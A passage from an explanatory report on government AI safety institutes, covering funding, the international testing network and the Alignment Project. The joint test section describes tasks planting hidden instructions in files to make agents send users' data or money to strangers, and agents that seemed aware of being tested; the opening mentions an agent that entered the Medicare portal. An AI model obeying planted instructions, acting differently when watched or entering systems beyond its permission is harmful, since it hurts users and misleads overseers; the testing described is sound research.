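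Albanese called Australia a "first mover". That is an overstatement, because the EU's AI Office had already had enforcement powers for three months. But a law that explicitly covers development would settle a question the EU is still arguing about, and would apply to internal agents like the one that entered the Medicare portal. Enforcing it against work done in California will still be difficult. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) notes that the government hasn't yet detailed the financial penalties, and that it is unclear whether the June breach broke any existing Australian law.

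The plan for independent evaluation matters most for the institute. If five companies each release three frontier models a year, testing every model thoroughly would take 3,000 days of work a year. That would require about 14 full-time testers, more than the institute's whole technical team in the estimate above, and cost over A$4 million in staff alone. Companies could hire private evaluators instead, but the regulator would still need people who can tell a good evaluation from a poor one.

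Neither Xinhua nor the Associated Press reports a budget for the regulator, or who will pay for it. Under the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, a July 2026 plan for national AI standards, large data centres must underwrite their own new power supply and pay the full cost of connecting to the grid. Baker McKenzie expects them to pay for any extra water infrastructure too (*Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*, 2026). Charging AI developers for their own supervision would follow the same principle, and they would be unlikely to leave over an industry fee of a few million dollars a year.

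The reported announcements included no new money for the institute either. The executive summary of the rapid review calls for better information sharing and stronger cyber security, but doesn't mention the institute. The institute was first funded through a mid-year budget update, which normally comes out in mid-December. If the next one includes no money for testers, the regulator will probably have to recruit them from the institute, which has perhaps ten.

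## Can small budgets be pooled? Canada, Asia and the international network

Other countries besides Australia have only a handful of testers. The Australian, Canadian and Singaporean institutes together have about $20 million a year, a quarter of what Britain spends. At the British cost of about $800,000 per member of technical staff, that would pay for a joint team of 25. Britain's institute had slightly more technical staff than that in May 2024, when it had already begun testing unreleased models, so the three countries could in principle fund a useful institute by pooling their budgets.

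In practice each country has kept its own institute, and the institutes share some of their tests, grants and information.

### Canada pays outside researchers

The Canadian institute opened in November 2024 with an initial budget of C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). It belongs to the federal innovation department, but the National Research Council leads projects that the government chooses, and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, funds projects that academics propose.

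CIFAR gets C$27 million for this. That probably comes out of the C$50 million, which would leave the government C$23 million, or C$4.6 million a year. At British costs, the annual sum would pay for about four technical staff.

The programme started slowly. It awarded C$2.4 million in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*), less than half of its average annual budget of C$5.4 million over five years. The first ten grants were worth C$100,000 each and lasted one year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Its directors chose to begin with current and emerging risks and leave aside the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten human survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*).

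Paying academics makes sense for Canada, which has some of the world's best-known AI researchers and couldn't hire many of them on government salaries. But a professor with a one-year grant can't replace a team that can test a new model within days. When the institute opened, a senior official told The Logic that the government hadn't decided whether to ask for models before their release. Canada still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026.

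Canada's AI strategy, published in June 2026, included C$50 million for the institute. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) doesn't say how many years the money covers or mention the C$50 million from 2024. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* describes it as an investment to expand the institute, and the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) also promised to expand the institute's ability to evaluate models. That wording suggests the money is new. If so, and if it covers five years, the budget will double to C$20 million a year (about US$14 million), nearly as much as the US centre has. But C$10 million a year remains the safer figure, because governments sometimes announce the same money twice.

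### The international network

At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco that November. The mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2024), lists them as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

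In December 2025 the international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a sharper focus on the science of testing. The new name leaves out the word "safety", as the names of the British institute and the US centre already did. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the same ten members as at the launch, without India.

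Members discuss how to test models and write down what they agree on. They continued this work at a later meeting in Seoul, and the network now has a best practice document, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Members also run tests together.

### A joint test in nine languages

The third joint test examined AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants, all the network's members except the United States. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the half on cyber security.

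For the first half, the testers prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others looked harmless but led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's private data or money to a stranger. The rest were ordinary requests that an agent could easily handle badly, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. The testers wrote simulated tools for the agent, so nothing it did could affect the real world.

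Two models attempted the tasks as agents, and two other models graded their attempts. Human annotators then made their own judgements, which determined the scores. An agent passed a malicious task by refusing it, and any other task by completing it without causing harm or, if the request was unclear, by asking the user a question.

| | Larger model, not downloadable | Smaller, downloadable model |
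|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 46% | 23% |
| Lowest and highest pass rate by language | 33% to 57% | 14% to 35% |

In the previous joint test, which used conversations, the best pass rates were around 99%. The two tests used different models and topics, but a drop this large suggests that models that behave well in chat are much less safe when they can take actions.

An agent could fail this test by doing harm, refusing a harmless request or being unable to work the tools. About 30% of harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures, so some of the weaker model's low score reflects incompetence. A more capable agent would make fewer such mistakes, but it might also complete more of the malicious tasks.

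The differences between languages are also uncertain. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 46%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, and the testers ran each combination of model and language only once. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but not for both models.

The lesson about automatic grading is probably the most useful for a small institute. One grading model disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient. An institute that saved money by letting a model do all its grading would often conclude that agents were safer than they were.

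Testing two agents on 156 tasks in nine languages takes 2,808 runs. If reading and grading each run takes ten minutes, one person would need 62 working days, but the nine participants can split the work and spend about seven days each. Sharing also helps because no single institute is likely to have fluent speakers of all nine languages.

The cyber security half was harder to share. Only three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

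### What the Asian institutes specialise in

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India have chosen different work for their institutes. The budget and staff figures below come from the veda.ng survey.

| Country | Host | Annual budget | Staff | Specialism | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | undisclosed | about 23 | coordinating ministries, guidance and standards | guides to evaluating AI systems and to attacking them in search of weaknesses (2024) |
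| South Korea | ETRI, a state-funded electronics research institute | undisclosed | undisclosed | testing methods | experiments on how a model's size and settings affect its test results |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | S$10m | undisclosed | testing in several languages | leading the fraud and leakage half of the third joint test |
| India | national AI programme, working through universities | undisclosed; ₹204.6m in total for "Safe & Trusted AI" | undisclosed | university research | funding for research on making a model forget particular data |

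Singapore has the most visible part in testing. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the fraud and leakage tests with Moonshot, a Singaporean testing tool, and wrote the grading guides for the other participants. It wants the method to become a common approach to testing frontier models in many languages, according to its *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”*. This may be starting to happen, since the third joint test reused much of the second one's method. Kate Chaney hopes Australia can buy this kind of lasting influence, which Singapore got on about a tenth of Britain's budget.

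Singapore also tests finished applications, such as a company's customer service chatbot. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* describes the country's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which tries out ways of testing products built on generative AI. This is sensible work for a country without early access, because the products are already in use and their owners want to know whether they work.

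South Korea's institute made a smaller contribution to the joint test. It repeated the tests while changing the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random the answers are. It ran the tests five times at each value from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and found no significant difference in safety, so other institutes can worry less about this setting. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, though in one family the smaller model did better on fraud. The cause is unclear, but the grading model may have made mistakes.

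Japan's influence is easier to see in standards. In 2024 its institute and the US standards agency published comparisons of the two countries' guidance on AI risks, which help companies that follow one country's guidance see what the other's adds. Japan also helped lead the third joint test, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). This kind of work depends more on patience and good contacts than on computing power, so a body with about 23 staff can do it well.

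India has a much smaller role in the network's tests, although the third test included two of its languages. Testers from other countries found that one of the models replied in Telugu to only about half of the Telugu tasks. India can read that result without having paid for it, but it had no part in choosing the tasks. Kenya took part and wrote ten fraud tasks of its own, including phishing and impersonation, which shows that a country doesn't need a large budget to put its own problems into a shared test.

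None of these countries has yet produced a test that AI companies everywhere must use, but they have gained a say in how governments test models. That influence could matter more if laws start to require testing.

### Learning without early access

A university with enough translators could have run the fraud and leakage tests, which didn't require an unreleased model. The tasks came mostly from public collections, the tools were simulations, and anyone could download one of the two agents.

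Members learned things that would have been expensive to find out alone, such as how often grading models make mistakes and which parts of a tool to translate. They also noticed agents that seemed to know they were in a simulation, at least twice with the larger model in English and five times with the smaller one. Britain's later disagreement with Anthropic over newer models' test results concerned an advanced form of the same problem.

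Tests on public models cannot replace early access, as Britain found in the autumn. Joint tests are also slow. The network published its first results in July 2025 and the full report six months later, in January 2026. AI companies can release several new models in that time.

A member without access to an unreleased model could still learn about it from Britain. Canada and Britain renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October 2026, just after the British institute regained access to new American models. They plan to share sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). Those reports could be more useful to Canada than any joint test. The two governments first announced a partnership in May 2024, but they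 are still only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

Only four of the network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so the other six can't use this route. Japan and Singapore may get some warnings through other private channels.

### The Alignment Project

The institutes can also pool money. The best example is the Alignment Project, a British-led fund for research into making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It started on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The UK government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, lists the Canadian institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, CIFAR and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences among the backers.

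Canada contributed C$1 million through CIFAR, a little over 3% of the whole fund, which the Government of Canada (2025) put at £15.9 million, or C$29 million. By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian institute and others had joined, and the total had risen to £27 million.

| Contribution | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Initial fund, July 2025 | over £15m | money for research projects |
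| Canada's part of that | up to C$1m (about £0.55m) | grants for Canadian research |
| AWS | up to £5m | cloud computing credits, apparently on top of the £15m |
| Added by February 2026 | £12m | split between cash and credits undisclosed |
| OpenAI's part of that | £5.6m | undisclosed |

The AWS credits appear to be separate from the £15 million available for research proposals, because the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes the computing budget separately. Anthropic was also to provide computing, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. It is less clear how much of the later £12 million is credits. If all of it were, the fund would have about £15 million in cash. If none of it were, the fund would have about £27 million, and if only OpenAI's contribution were, about £21 million.

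The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute invited 101 full proposals and funded 60, or about one application in 13. The funded projects share £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. Canada's whole contribution would pay for little more than one average-sized project.

The first grants support economists at Yale and MIT who are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. They also support a Stanford team that is developing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce. Another grant supports LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, which is building an AI system with one part that proposes hypotheses and a separate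 part that checks them.

Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board. This doesn't show that he influenced the award, since expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the proposals. But the field has so few leading researchers that a fund's advisers will often have links to applicants, and the fund should publish how it handles those links.

Canada probably gained most from the selection process, which the British institute organised. If each of the 800 first-round applications took one day of expert time, assessing them would take one person more than three and a half years. Canadian researchers could also compete for the rest of the money.

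Yet Canada reserved its contribution for Canadian research (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*), so the money wasn't really pooled. This restriction makes the spending easier to defend at home, but if every government did the same, the fund would be a set of national programmes with a shared application form, and the best proposals wouldn't always get funded.

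### What pooling costs

Pooling makes the work more complicated. Seah and colleagues credit 70 contributors to the third joint test. If each spent only two weeks on it, that would be 700 days of work, enough for three or four thorough tests of single models at the 200 days assumed earlier. In the Alignment Project, the British institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the fund in general, and the rules on publishing results depend on which funder pays. These problems are tolerable for research, but they would be serious for a team that has to test a new model within a week.

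More members also make it harder to keep secrets. A company may trust the British institute with a dangerous model but not nine other governments, and one leak could end the arrangement for everyone. The joint test avoided the problem by using tasks that posed little risk. Seah and colleagues also don't name the models, so a hospital can't use the scores to decide which AI agent to buy.

The Alignment Project's dependence on Britain has already caused difficulties. In February 2026, the UK government promised a second round of grants that summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). By August, the UK AI Security Institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants (*The Alignment Project*). The fund lists 16 backers, but Britain has the staff and the application system, so the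 others can't easily run the next round without it.

Access to models also depends on Washington, and countries that rely on the same tester all lose access when it does. During the six weeks in the autumn when Britain couldn't test the newest American models, its partners couldn't have learned about them from British tests.

Voluntary contributions also make it easy for members to wait for others to pay. Of the network's ten members, only Britain, Canada and Australia appear among the Alignment Project's backers, but the others can read whatever its researchers publish. CERN, the European physics laboratory, deals with this problem by charging each member state a subscription based on its national income.

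Governments have recently shown interest in something stronger than the present network. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The day after Finland's president published the text of the call, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his G7 counterparts about setting up an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he’s working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*).

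Such a body would match the British institute's budget if the 21 countries and the Commission each paid $3.6 million a year, which is less than Australia, Canada or Singapore spends now. Each member would still need a few experts at home to use its findings. A body backed by laws in all those countries could also demand access to models in return for access to a very large market, which none of the small institutes can do alone. But the United States would still have to let American companies hand over their unreleased models.
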